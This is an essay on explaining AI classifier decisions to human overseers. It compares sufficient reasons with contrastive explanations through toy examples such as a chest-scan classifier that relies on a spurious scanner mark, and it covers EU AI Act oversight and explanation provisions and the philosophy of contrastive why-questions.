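# Sufficient reasons or contrastive explanations for people who oversee AI systems

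## What an explanation should do for someone overseeing an AI system

There are two precise ways to explain why an AI system refused a loan or moved a patient up a waiting list. A sufficient reason gives facts about the case that guaranteed the decision, whatever the other facts were. A contrastive explanation gives a smallest change to the case that would have altered the decision. Computer scientists have worked out both in detail, but it is less clear which is more useful to an overseer, meaning a person who must judge whether an AI system's decisions rest on acceptable grounds and who can object or intervene.

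A loan application shows how the two can come apart. The applicant earns €24,000 a year, lives in the north of the city, has held the same job for six years and has no debts. The bank's system turns the application down. Suppose that it turns down everyone who both earns less than €30,000 and lives in the north, and accepts everyone else. Then a sufficient reason for the refusal is that the applicant earns less than €30,000 and lives in the north. Given those two facts, nothing else on the form could have saved the application. A contrastive explanation is that the bank would have lent the money if the applicant had earned €30,000 or more. (An address in the south would have worked equally well, so there is a second contrastive explanation, but the bank's software may report only one.)

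Both sentences are true. But a compliance officer at the bank who reads only the contrastive explanation, which mentions income, learns nothing about the address, while the sufficient reason does mention it. The address ought to worry her, because where people live often correlates with their ethnic origin. However, one refusal is weak evidence for preferring sufficient reasons. Under a slightly different rule, the contrastive explanation would have named the address and a sufficient reason could have left it out. Whichever explanation mentions the address, the officer still has to recognise it as a bad ground for refusal.

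### Features, classifiers and bad rules

A feature is one input variable, such as income. An instance is one complete assignment of values to the features, such as a filled-in application form. If features 1 to n take their values in the sets D₁, …, Dₙ, an instance is a member of D₁ × … × Dₙ. A classifier is a function f that assigns to each instance one member of a set K of classes. This definition does not depend on how the class is computed, so a three-line rule and a large neural network are the same classifier if they give every instance the same class.

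The main example from here on is a made-up classifier that sorts chest scans into two classes, urgent and routine. It has three features, and each is either present or absent:

- S: the image carries a mark left by the intensive-care scanner
- A: the image shows an opacity, a pale patch where healthy lung looks dark
- B: the patient's record includes a fever

The classifier marks a scan urgent if S or (A and B), written f(S, A, B) = S ∨ (A ∧ B), where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The three features have two values each, so there are eight possible instances. The classifier marks five of them urgent: the four with the scanner's mark, and the one without it that has both the opacity and the fever.

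A doctor could defend the part about opacity and fever, but not the part about the mark, because S is a fact about the machine that took the picture. The classifier could have picked up the mark because intensive-care patients are very ill, so the mark goes with urgent cases in the hospital's old records. Suppose the correct rule is "A and B". The classifier is then wrong on three of the eight instances, those that have the mark but lack the opacity, the fever or both. If the hospital's records contain almost no such patients, the classifier will score almost perfectly on them. But if the hospital starts sending its outpatients through the intensive-care scanner, the classifier will label all of them urgent and move them up the queue.

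The dependence on S is a spurious rule, meaning that it relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't justify it. The example is invented, but the fault is common. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The share of patients with pneumonia also differed between hospitals, so the network could predict pneumonia from the markers instead of from the lungs. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

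Ordinary testing is poor at catching such rules because, as Delzer and Bender explain, developers usually test a model on data held out from the same collection as the training data. If the marker goes with pneumonia in the training data, it does so in the test data too, and a model that relies on the marker passes. Average accuracy also gives little weight to the small groups of patients in whom the cue and the illness don't occur together. Neural networks are prone to learning such rules because, when several cues predict the answer, they tend to use whichever is simplest to fit.

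A misaligned rule is a dependence that serves an aim other than the one the system's designers or overseers intend. For example, the scan classifier's supplier might have trained it to predict which patients would bring in the most revenue, and it might mark a scan urgent whenever the patient held a generous insurance policy. The policy does predict revenue at this hospital, and probably at others, so the cue is not an accident of the data. Testing a model on patients from elsewhere can expose a spurious rule, because the cue stops working and accuracy falls. The same test may not expose a misaligned rule if the testers score the model against the same wrong target, so someone has to examine the grounds for the decisions and object to them.

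Explanation methods for examining the grounds of a model's decisions are either local or global. A local explanation accounts for one decision. Delzer and Bender give as examples heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the result, and methods that build a minimally altered image that the model would classify differently. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. For the scan classifier, the formula S ∨ (A ∧ B) is a complete global explanation, and an overseer who could read it would need nothing else. Nobody has such a formula for a large neural network. The global methods in use describe the model's behaviour only partially, for instance by generating an artificial input that maximises the score for one class.

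Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are usually local, meaning that each explains a single case. An overseer wants to know what rule the system follows, so she has to judge the whole system from explanations of particular cases. Some tools automate part of that step. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, collects heat maps for many images and sorts them into clusters, in the hope that each cluster corresponds to one strategy the model uses. Delzer and Bender found that it struggled when the features were complex and when very few images lacked the spurious cue. Those conditions are also hard for a person reading explanations, because a sample of a handful of cases may not include a revealing one.

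### Three things an explanation can be for

How good an explanation is depends on what the person receiving it is trying to do. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the explainable-AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, cites psychological work by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which the learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation. Explanations of AI decisions can serve at least three goals, which writers on the subject easily confuse: telling an affected person what to change, helping a user decide whether to rely on one answer, and helping an overseer find a bad rule.

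A refused loan applicant wants to know what would get her the loan, so the explanation should name the smallest change that is within her power. She can at least try to earn €6,000 more, but she can't become ten years younger, so a considerate designer would filter out suggestions about age. An overseer, however, needs to know if a different age would have reversed the decision, because age may be a protected feature, on which the decision ought not to depend. People can seldom change protected features, so an explanation tool tuned to give helpful advice can hide discrimination even if all its explanations are true.

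A user has to decide whether to rely on a particular answer. A radiologist, for example, must accept or overrule "urgent" before the next patient comes in. An explanation helps her if it leads her to accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers measure how well the person and the machine perform together, as well as testing each separately. But good decisions about single answers can leave a bad rule uncorrected. Suppose a scan bears the scanner's mark and shows an opacity, and the patient has a fever. "Urgent" is correct and the radiologist is right to accept it, but because of the mark, the classifier would have given the same answer for a patient with a clear lung and a normal temperature. A sound rule can also give a wrong answer when the opacity is an old scar, and a radiologist who overrules that answer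 hasn't found a fault in the rule.

For the overseer, a single decision matters mainly as evidence about the rule behind it. She may be content with an explanation that no applicant could act on, and she may learn more from a correct decision than from a mistaken one. She needs to find out that the system depends on the scanner's mark, and this takes two steps. First, the explanation has to include the mark. This is partly a mathematical matter, because given a classifier and an exact definition of an explanation, one can prove which features must appear. Explanations can fail at this step when nobody suspected the cue in advance. Second, the overseer has to notice the mark among everything else in the explanation and see that it is no reason to treat a case as urgent. Only experiments with people can settle how often overseers do this.

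The second step requires judgement that no explanation provides. Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten's list of social problems with opaque algorithms, which distinguishes an algorithm too complex for a layperson to follow from one that people understand well enough but whose agreement with a legal or moral code still needs to be explained. Explaining how a complex algorithm works can tell the compliance officer that the address affects the decision, but she has to use her own understanding of lending law and fairness to judge whether that is allowed.

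The standard for comparing sufficient reasons with contrastive explanations is how well they help an overseer find bad rules. Much of the evidence about explanations bears on this only indirectly, because a study can show that people like an explanation, or predict the model better with it, without giving them a faulty model to catch. Bug detection, in which people look for the machine's faults, would be a more direct test, and Mueller and colleagues name it as a promising task for evaluating explanations.

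### How European law separates the recipients

The European Union's AI Act also treats the overseer and the affected person separately. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must deliver it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the system's recommendations. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example and prescribes no form of explanation. It is also unclear how far "anomalies" would cover the scan classifier, which behaves normally by every routine measure until the hospital changes how it uses its scanners.

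Article 86, in the Commission's text, gives a person affected by a decision the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the part a high-risk AI system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services among the annex's fields.

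As of December 2026, the oversight duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the block of requirements that contains Article 14 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. These requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. According to *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, the later date covers medical devices, so a scan classifier sold as a medical device would probably have until August 2028.

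Article 86 is in another chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. On a plain reading, it has applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unsettled how a court would reconcile the two.

In the meantime, people can turn to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In the leading case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The dispute over what Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to disclose reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gave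 its judgment on 27 February 2025. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for the processing must do more than hand over the algorithm. They must describe the procedure and principles actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data went into the decision and how.

The Court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This would be a contrastive explanation, though the Court neither used that term nor required one. Such an explanation suits a customer who wants to understand and challenge one refusal. If the firm tells her that a longer payment history would have changed the outcome, she can check whether it has her history right. But she won't learn how the firm scores everyone else, which someone overseeing the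 scoring would need to know.

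## Sufficient reasons and how they are found

A sufficient reason applies to more cases than the one it explains. The compliance officer who reads the sufficient reason for the loan refusal also learns that the bank refuses everyone else with a low income and an address in the north. This follows from the formal definition, which requires the same decision in every possible case that shares those features.

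Let v = (v₁, …, vₙ) be the instance to explain, and let X be a set of features. Fix the features in X at the values they have in v and fill in the others in any way at all. Each instance that results is a completion of X. The set X is sufficient for the decision if every completion gets the same class as v:

for every x in D₁ × … × Dₙ, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v).

A single completion with a different class disqualifies X. The set of all n features is always sufficient, because its only completion is v itself, but it explains nothing. So a sufficient reason must also be minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it is sufficient. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) calls such a set an abductive explanation, or AXp. To check that X is minimal, it is enough to test each set formed by removing one feature from X. Adding features to a sufficient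 set only rules out completions, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, at least one of these sets would be too.

A chest scan has the scanner's mark (S), the opacity (A) and the fever (B), so the classifier S ∨ (A ∧ B) marks it urgent. Fixing S alone leaves four completions, all urgent. Fixing A and B leaves two, both urgent. Neither A nor B is sufficient alone, because a scan with only one of them and no mark is routine. Every other sufficient set contains S and something superfluous, so the decision has exactly two sufficient reasons, {S} and {A, B}. Both correctly explain the decision, but only {A, B} gives a medical ground for it.

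Logicians knew of these sets long before anyone wanted to explain a classifier. An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if removing any condition would break that guarantee. The prime implicants of S ∨ (A ∧ B) are S and A ∧ B. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines a sufficient reason as a prime implicant of the decision that is also true of the instance. If a scan shows the mark but no opacity, and the patient has a fever, the only sufficient reason is {S}. For a routine scan, the sufficient reasons come from the prime implicants of the negated formula. If the patient has a fever but the scan shows neither the mark nor an opacity, the sufficient reason is the absence of both.

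A formula as written does not always show every reason. For example, (P ∧ T) ∨ (Q ∧ ¬T) has a third prime implicant, P ∧ Q, because the formula is true whenever P and Q both hold, whatever T is. Darwiche and Hirth point out that some algorithms collect only enough prime implicants to restate the formula, so they can miss a reason such as P ∧ Q.

Both reasons for the urgent scan are subset-minimal, but only {S} is smallest. Software usually looks for a subset-minimal reason, because a smallest one is much harder to compute. In this example, a tool that always returned the smallest reason would show the overseer the mark, but only by luck. If the spurious rule had required two marks and the sound rule a single symptom, the tool would have shown the symptom instead.

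### Finding a reason by deletion

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) describes a simple way to compute a subset-minimal reason using a solver, a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that there are none. Here, the constraints describe the classifier. For a neural network, Ignatiev and colleagues wrote the arithmetic of each unit as linear constraints with some on/off variables.

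The procedure starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and then goes through the features one by one. It frees a feature and gives the solver three demands: obey the classifier, keep the features that are still fixed, and produce a different class. If the solver proves that this is impossible, the feature was not needed and stays free. If the solver finds such an instance, the procedure fixes the feature again and keeps it for good. With n features this takes n calls to the solver. Two runs on the urgent scan look like this:

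| Order | Feature freed | Features still fixed | Can the scan become routine? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | S | A, B | No | S stays free |
| | A | B | Yes: fever only | Keep A |
| | B | A | Yes: opacity only | Keep B |
| A, B, S | A | S, B | No | A stays free |
| | B | S | No | B stays free |
| | S | none | Yes: all three absent | Keep S |

The first run returns {A, B} and the second returns {S}. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with S return {A, B} and the other four return {S}. A feature that comes up early tends to be dropped because the features still fixed are enough to keep the decision the same. Someone who put the scanner's mark in the first column of the data file could therefore unintentionally hide it from every overseer who runs the software on such scans. An overseer has to suspect the mark before she knows to move it to the end of the order. Moving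 it there generally makes it more likely to appear in the result, and guarantees that it does in this case.

Deletion is useful even for models that people regard as readable. Marques-Silva takes a published decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions and a position whose path through the tree tests five squares. Two of those squares determine the tree's answer, whatever is in the other three, so the obvious explanation, which lists all five, includes three that aren't needed.

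A drawback of the basic definition is that it fixes features at exact values. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) use a classifier that turns a student's marks into a grade. The final score is the higher of a weighted average of quiz, exam and homework marks and the mark for an optional project. For a student with 5 in the quiz and 8 for the project, the sufficient reason for a B is "quiz = 5 and project = 8". This suggests that a 6 in the quiz might have changed the grade. Izza and colleagues widen each value as far as they can while still guaranteeing the same grade, and one result is "quiz at most 6.6 and project between 7 and 8.8". Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes a similar remedy, which he calls a general reason. In his example, a decision tree says yes to a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The general reason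 is that the person is either at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. These cut-offs tell an overseer much more about the role of age than "aged 42" does.

### All the reasons at once

Since one reason may be the harmless one, an overseer would like to see them all. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons, that is, the sufficient reasons joined by "or". Their example is a made-up college that admits applicants by the rule

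E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W),

where E means that the applicant passed the entrance exam, F that this is a first application, G that the applicant has good grades, and W that the applicant has work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before, has poor grades and has worked. There are two sufficient reasons for admitting him, {E, ¬F} and {E, W}, so the complete reason is E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). Susan also passed the exam. She is a first-time applicant with good grades and no work experience, and the only sufficient reason for admitting her is {E, G}. The college admitted the two of them on different grounds, which nobody could tell from the decisions alone.

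A characteristic is necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason. Passing the exam is necessary for Greg's admission, but having worked is not. If exactly one necessary characteristic changes, the decision always changes, but if two change together, it may not. For example, P, Q and T are all necessary when the rule is (P ∧ Q ∧ T) ∨ (¬P ∧ ¬Q ∧ T) and all three hold. Reversing both P and Q leaves the decision the same, but the sufficient reason for it is now ¬P ∧ ¬Q ∧ T.

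Darwiche and Hirth are strict about the word "because". They allow "admitted because she passed the exam and has good grades" for Susan, since she has only one sufficient reason, but they allow no such sentence for Greg. They do offer a form of words for hypothetical cases: the decision would stand "even if" some characteristics were reversed, "because" of others. To test such a statement, one reverses the characteristics after "even if" and checks that those after "because" form the complete reason in the altered case. Suppose that the college changes its rule so that a rich hometown (R) counts as much as good grades:

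E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W ∨ R).

Susan passed the exam (E) and comes from a rich hometown (R). If her grades had been poor, {E, R} would have been the only sufficient reason left, and the college would still have admitted her because of it.

I think statements of this kind could be the most useful product of the theory for an overseer.

For the urgent scan, the complete reason is S ∨ (A ∧ B), which is also the classifier's whole rule. The scan has no necessary characteristics, so no single change would make it routine. The classifier would have marked it urgent even if the lung had been clear, because of the scanner's mark, and a doctor would easily see the problem with that. But the scan would also have been urgent without the mark, because of the opacity and the fever, so a tool still has to pick which characteristic to reverse.

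Complete reasons also have practical limits. Darwiche and Hirth compute them quickly, but only for classifiers already compiled into a suitable logical circuit. Researchers have done this for Bayesian networks and some types of neural network. Darwiche accepts that the formula for a complete reason can be too complex for people to interpret.

### One decision can have millions of reasons

The scan has two sufficient reasons and Greg has two, but these are toy examples. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how fast the number can grow. Take a full binary decision tree in which every node tests a different feature, and an instance for which every branch would lead to the same answer. Let σ(d) be the number of sufficient reasons when the tree has depth d. A reason can include the feature at the root, and then it needs only a reason from the branch that the instance follows,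 which gives σ(d) possibilities for a tree one level deeper. Or it can leave the root out, and then it needs a reason from each of the two branches, which gives σ(d)² more. Hence

σ(1) = 1 and σ(d + 1) = σ(d)² + σ(d).

The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. A tree of depth six tests at most six features for any one decision, yet that decision can have more than three million sufficient reasons. No overseer will read them all, and if a feature is missing from the one or ten she sees, that is poor evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

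### Inputs that never occur

The guarantee in a sufficient reason covers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a pregnant man, which can make reasons longer than necessary. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. The reason "drug A and not drug B" can then be shortened to "drug A", which covers the same patients.

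Gorji and Rubin restrict the "for every" to instances that satisfy known constraints. In one example, a company shortlists a graduate who took Probability and Artificial Intelligence but neither Logic nor Knowledge Representation. The ordinary sufficient reason is that the student took Probability and Artificial Intelligence and did not take Logic. But the school requires Probability before Artificial Intelligence, so the reason can leave out Probability. They prove that every ordinary reason contains a constrained one, so constraints can shorten reasons but never force them to be longer. However, counting impossible instances as refusals, instead of disregarding them, makes the reasons for acceptance as long as possible.

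Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, analyse a new problem that constraints create. A constrained reason can include a feature that the classifier never uses, simply because that feature goes along with one it does use. In one of their constructions, the classifier uses a single feature, which is present exactly when at least about half of the others are. With 21 features, one decision then has 184,756 superfluous reasons besides the real one. Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing reasons by coverage, the set of possible instances to which a reason applies, and discarding a reason if another one covers all the same instances and more.

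For the scan classifier, however, constraints can hide the fault. Suppose that every marked scan in the hospital's old records came from a patient with both an opacity and a fever, and that a tool uses this as a constraint, S → (A ∧ B). The constraint rules out three of the eight instances, the same three that the classifier gets wrong. On the other five, the faulty classifier agrees with the correct rule, "A and B". Constrained reasons depend only on the possible instances, so the two now have identical reasons for every decision. For the scan with all three features, both have {S} and {A, B}, so {S} no longer shows that the classifier uses the mark. Comparing coverage then removes {S} altogether, because {S} applies to only one possible instance, while {A, B} applies to that one and another.

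An overseer can safely accept a constraint that holds by definition or by regulation. A regularity in the training data is less safe, because it may be the coincidence that produced the spurious rule. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extract background knowledge from a dataset and find that it shortens explanations. But their method also reports which pieces of knowledge went into each explanation, so that a person can examine them. In the hospital, an overseer could catch such a coincidence by reading that report.

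### Reasons that hold almost always

The definition is also strict about rare cases. If one bizarre combination among billions would change the class, a feature has to go into the reason to exclude it. Critics have long complained that this makes reasons too long to be informative, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, describe the usual response, which is to ask for a high probability instead of certainty. Choose a threshold δ between 0 and 1 and a probability distribution over instances. A set X is a δ-sufficient reason for the decision on v if

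Pr( f(z) = f(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X ) ≥ δ,

where z is an instance drawn from the distribution. Setting δ = 1 brings back the strict version, provided that every instance has some chance of coming up. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) uses the simplest distribution, in which all completions are equally likely and the probability is just the share of completions that keep the class.

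When the guarantee is relaxed, adding a feature to X can lower the probability. For example, the classifier correctly labels as urgent a scan with an opacity and a fever but no mark. If all completions count equally and nothing is fixed, five of the eight instances are urgent, so the probability is 0.625. Fixing the opacity raises it to 0.75. Also fixing the absence of the mark lowers it to 0.5, because this excludes the two completions with the mark, both of which are urgent. With δ = 0.7, the opacity therefore qualifies alone but not in combination with the absence of the mark.

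Because of this, the deletion procedure can return a set that is not minimal. If δ = 0.7 and the procedure frees this scan's features in the order A, B, S, then freeing A leaves a probability of 0.5, which is below δ, so the procedure keeps A. It keeps B for the same reason. Freeing S leaves a probability of 1, so it drops S. The procedure returns {A, B}, although either feature alone would be sufficient. This can't happen in the strict version, because a feature that was needed once stays needed as others are freed.

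A probabilistic reason can also mislead the overseer, because its strength can depend on a feature that it doesn't mention. In the example, "opacity" seems medically sound, but it reaches a probability of 0.75 only because of the spurious rule. Under the correct rule, fixing the opacity would give a probability of 0.5.

The best-known method of this kind is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced for models whose inner workings are unavailable. It needs only to run the model on new inputs and does not use a solver. For a text, an anchor is a set of its words. The method generates many copies of the text that keep those words and change others at random, then estimates the anchor's precision as the share of copies that receive the original class. The anchor's coverage is the probability that a randomly altered copy of the text contains all its words. As *Understanding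 Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains, the aim is the greatest coverage at a prescribed precision, but the standard software looks for the shortest anchor because shorter anchors tend to have greater coverage. According to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), the default error tolerance is 0.05. *A Sea of Words* (2022) gives an example in which four words form an anchor for a positive classification, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

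An anchor's quality depends on the altered copies of the text used to find it, and these treat words as independent of one another. *A Sea of Words* also proves that Anchors can leave out a word that matters if the text repeats it often enough. Suppose that a classifier labels a text urgent whenever it contains a certain code word, that the text contains the word five times, and that the sampler removes each occurrence with probability one half. All five are removed in only one copy out of 32. About 97% of the copies therefore stay urgent with no words fixed, so the empty anchor passes the default threshold and the explanation omits the only word that affects the label.

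Solvers can repair some of these omissions. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) describes how to compute the smallest set of words to add to an anchor so that it guarantees the model's output under every alteration in a chosen set. If those alterations include removing every occurrence of the code word, the repaired explanation has to include that word.

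## Contrastive why-questions in philosophy

Many philosophers think the question "Why did the classifier mark this scan urgent?" is incomplete. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and different alternatives call for different answers. A sufficient reason answers the question as worded, with no alternative specified.

Fred Dretske showed in *Contrastive Statements* (1972) that whether an explanation is true can depend on the alternative being considered. In his example, Clyde marries Bertha because he needs a wife to qualify for an inheritance. It is true that Clyde *married* Bertha for the inheritance, but false that he married *Bertha* for the inheritance, since any other wife would have done. Both claims are about the same wedding, but the first contrasts it with staying single and the second with marrying someone else.

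In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel uses the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, mentions one of many other alternatives, painting the banks pink. In "why P rather than Q?", philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil.

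*The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) gives the best-known formal account. It divides a why-question into a topic P, a contrast class X containing P and its alternatives, and a relevance relation R, which determines what sort of fact can count as an answer. An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is correct only if P and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A bears relation R to P and X. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a tower's height would normally explain the length of its shadow, but the builder wanted the shadow to reach a certain terrace. If someone asks about the builder's plans, the shadow can explain the height. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that without restrictions on R, anything can explain anything.

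An overseer must also be careful about R. "Why urgent?" can be a question about what the classifier responded to or about the medical grounds for treating the patient quickly. When the scanner's mark, the opacity and the fever are all present, "opacity and fever" fully answers the medical question, but giving only that answer would leave the bad rule hidden. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, Miller (2018) calls an answer of this kind a justification, which shows why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it.

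Even with R restricted to causes, a question without a foil has many answers. Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car jointly made a car crash inevitable, or at least much more likely. Each of these had its own causes, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless. People who argue about "the" cause of the crash disagree only about which part of this history matters for their purposes. Adding a foil to the question is one way to indicate which part that is.

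### Lipton's difference condition

Lewis also had a proposal about how foils do this, which Lipton describes and criticises in *Making a Difference*. Lewis says that a cause of E explains why E happened rather than F if it would not also have helped to bring about F, had F happened instead. For example, Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash had invited him. He also wanted to see friends, but that doesn't explain the choice, because he had friends in Oxford too and would have gone there partly to see them.

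Now suppose Oxford had also invited him. The invitation from Monash would no longer explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, but it would still pass Lewis's test, since it would never have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton concludes that an explanation must cite an actual difference between the two cases. Under his difference condition, to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q.

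The standard example is paresis, a disease of the brain that can follow untreated syphilis. Smith has it and Jones does not. Here P is "Smith has paresis" and Q is "Jones has paresis". Smith's syphilis is a cause of P, and the corresponding event would be syphilis in Jones. If Jones never had syphilis, that event is absent, and Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why only Smith has paresis, and we have to look for some other difference between them.

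As Sober notes, only people with advanced syphilis can develop paresis, and most of them don't, so Smith's syphilis did not guarantee his paresis. Suppose paresis requires both syphilis and some unidentified susceptibility, and Smith has both. A sufficient reason for his paresis would have to include the susceptibility, so a doctor who doesn't know about it cannot give one. But if Jones never had syphilis, the doctor can still explain why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis by citing Smith's syphilis.

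The same feature of the condition is a drawback for an overseer, because the explanation leaves out whatever the foil case shares with the fact, however much the outcome depends on it. If Jones had syphilis but lacked the susceptibility, the correct answer cites the susceptibility and omits the syphilis. Someone who asks why one intensive-care patient received a different form of treatment from another will not be told about a scanner's mark that appears on both scans.

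Lipton admits that his condition is incomplete. He does not define which events "correspond", and he does not say what to do when there are several differences, some with opposing effects. The condition also fits badly when there is only one case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which a corresponding rise is missing.

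Sober gives similar counterexamples. If a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails, although heads and tails don't have separate histories to compare. He proposes instead that X explains why E is true rather than A if X describes, adequately and truly, what caused both E and the absence of A, and if X makes E more probable than A. Suppose someone draws a green ball at random from an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and 80% are red. The contents of the urn explain why the ball is green rather than purple, because purple had no chance, but not why it is green rather than red, which was more likely.

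A further difficulty is that we often explain an event by something that didn't happen, but indefinitely many things don't happen on any occasion. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, use a slightly amended version of the difference condition to select the absences that matter. Listing the missing features is easy for the scan classifier, which has only three, but harder for an email classifier, because any email lacks almost every word in the dictionary. Comparing the email with one particular email that got a different label makes the list of missing words much shorter.

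### Foils that could also have happened

Smith and Jones could both have had paresis, whereas Johnson and Christie cannot both win a race outright. Lipton calls the first kind of foil compatible with the fact and the second incompatible. He emphasizes compatible foils because they are counterexamples to a simple theory, which he associates with Dennis Temple. On that theory, we explain why P rather than Q happened by explaining P and then observing that P ruled out Q. This doesn't work for Smith and Jones, because Smith's paresis did not rule out Jones having it too.

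Both kinds of foil come up when people question an AI system. "Why is this scan urgent rather than routine?" has an incompatible foil, since a scan gets one label. "Why is this patient's scan urgent when that patient's isn't?" has a compatible one. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose classification Miller reports, also distinguish contrasts over time. An overseer would ask about one if the bank refused an application in June that it had accepted in March.

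Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, treats the paresis question as two questions, why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. The same generalisation about syphilis answers both. He calls this a contrast of parallels, and argues that treating Jones's paresis as an ordinary foil has misled people. His description suits classifiers well, because two patients' scans go through the same function.

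Lipton thinks that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, we are often asking indirectly about Smith. We want to know what would have been different earlier if Smith had stayed well, which is a very vague question because he could have stayed well in many ways. A foil can reduce the vagueness by making the alternative more specific, as "Johnson lost to Christie" is easier to think about than "Johnson lost". It can also hold part of the past fixed. If we compare India in a year of famine with other countries that had the same drought, India's lack of food reserves stands out. If we compare it with India in other years, when it also had no reserves, the drought stands out.

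Suppose that an overseer has three scans in front of her:

| Scan | Scanner's mark | Opacity | Fever | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | Urgent |
| Second | No | Yes | No | Routine |
| Third | No | No | Yes | Routine |

If she asks why the first scan is urgent when the second isn't, only the mark can explain the difference, because the scans are otherwise the same. If she chooses the third scan as the foil, all three features differ, and she can't tell from the labels alone whether the mark or the opacity was responsible. Lipton modelled his condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which relies on comparisons like the one between the first two scans.

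Lipton remarks that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself in a world where the effect did not occur. We cannot do this for Smith, so we compare him with Jones. It is easy for a classifier, since anyone with access to the software can alter one feature and run it again. But an overseer's foil is still vague if she gives only the label "routine", because a scan can come to have that label in several ways and she has not chosen among them.

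### Is every explanation contrastive?

Dretske's and Garfinkel's examples show that some why-questions have hidden foils, and contrastivists hold that all why-questions do. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* sets out the main argument for this view using a piece of copper that burns green. "Why did it burn green?" could mean "Why did it burn green rather than yellow?" or "Why did it burn green rather than not burn?", and these need different answers. Contrastivists conclude that nobody can answer the question properly until someone supplies the foil.

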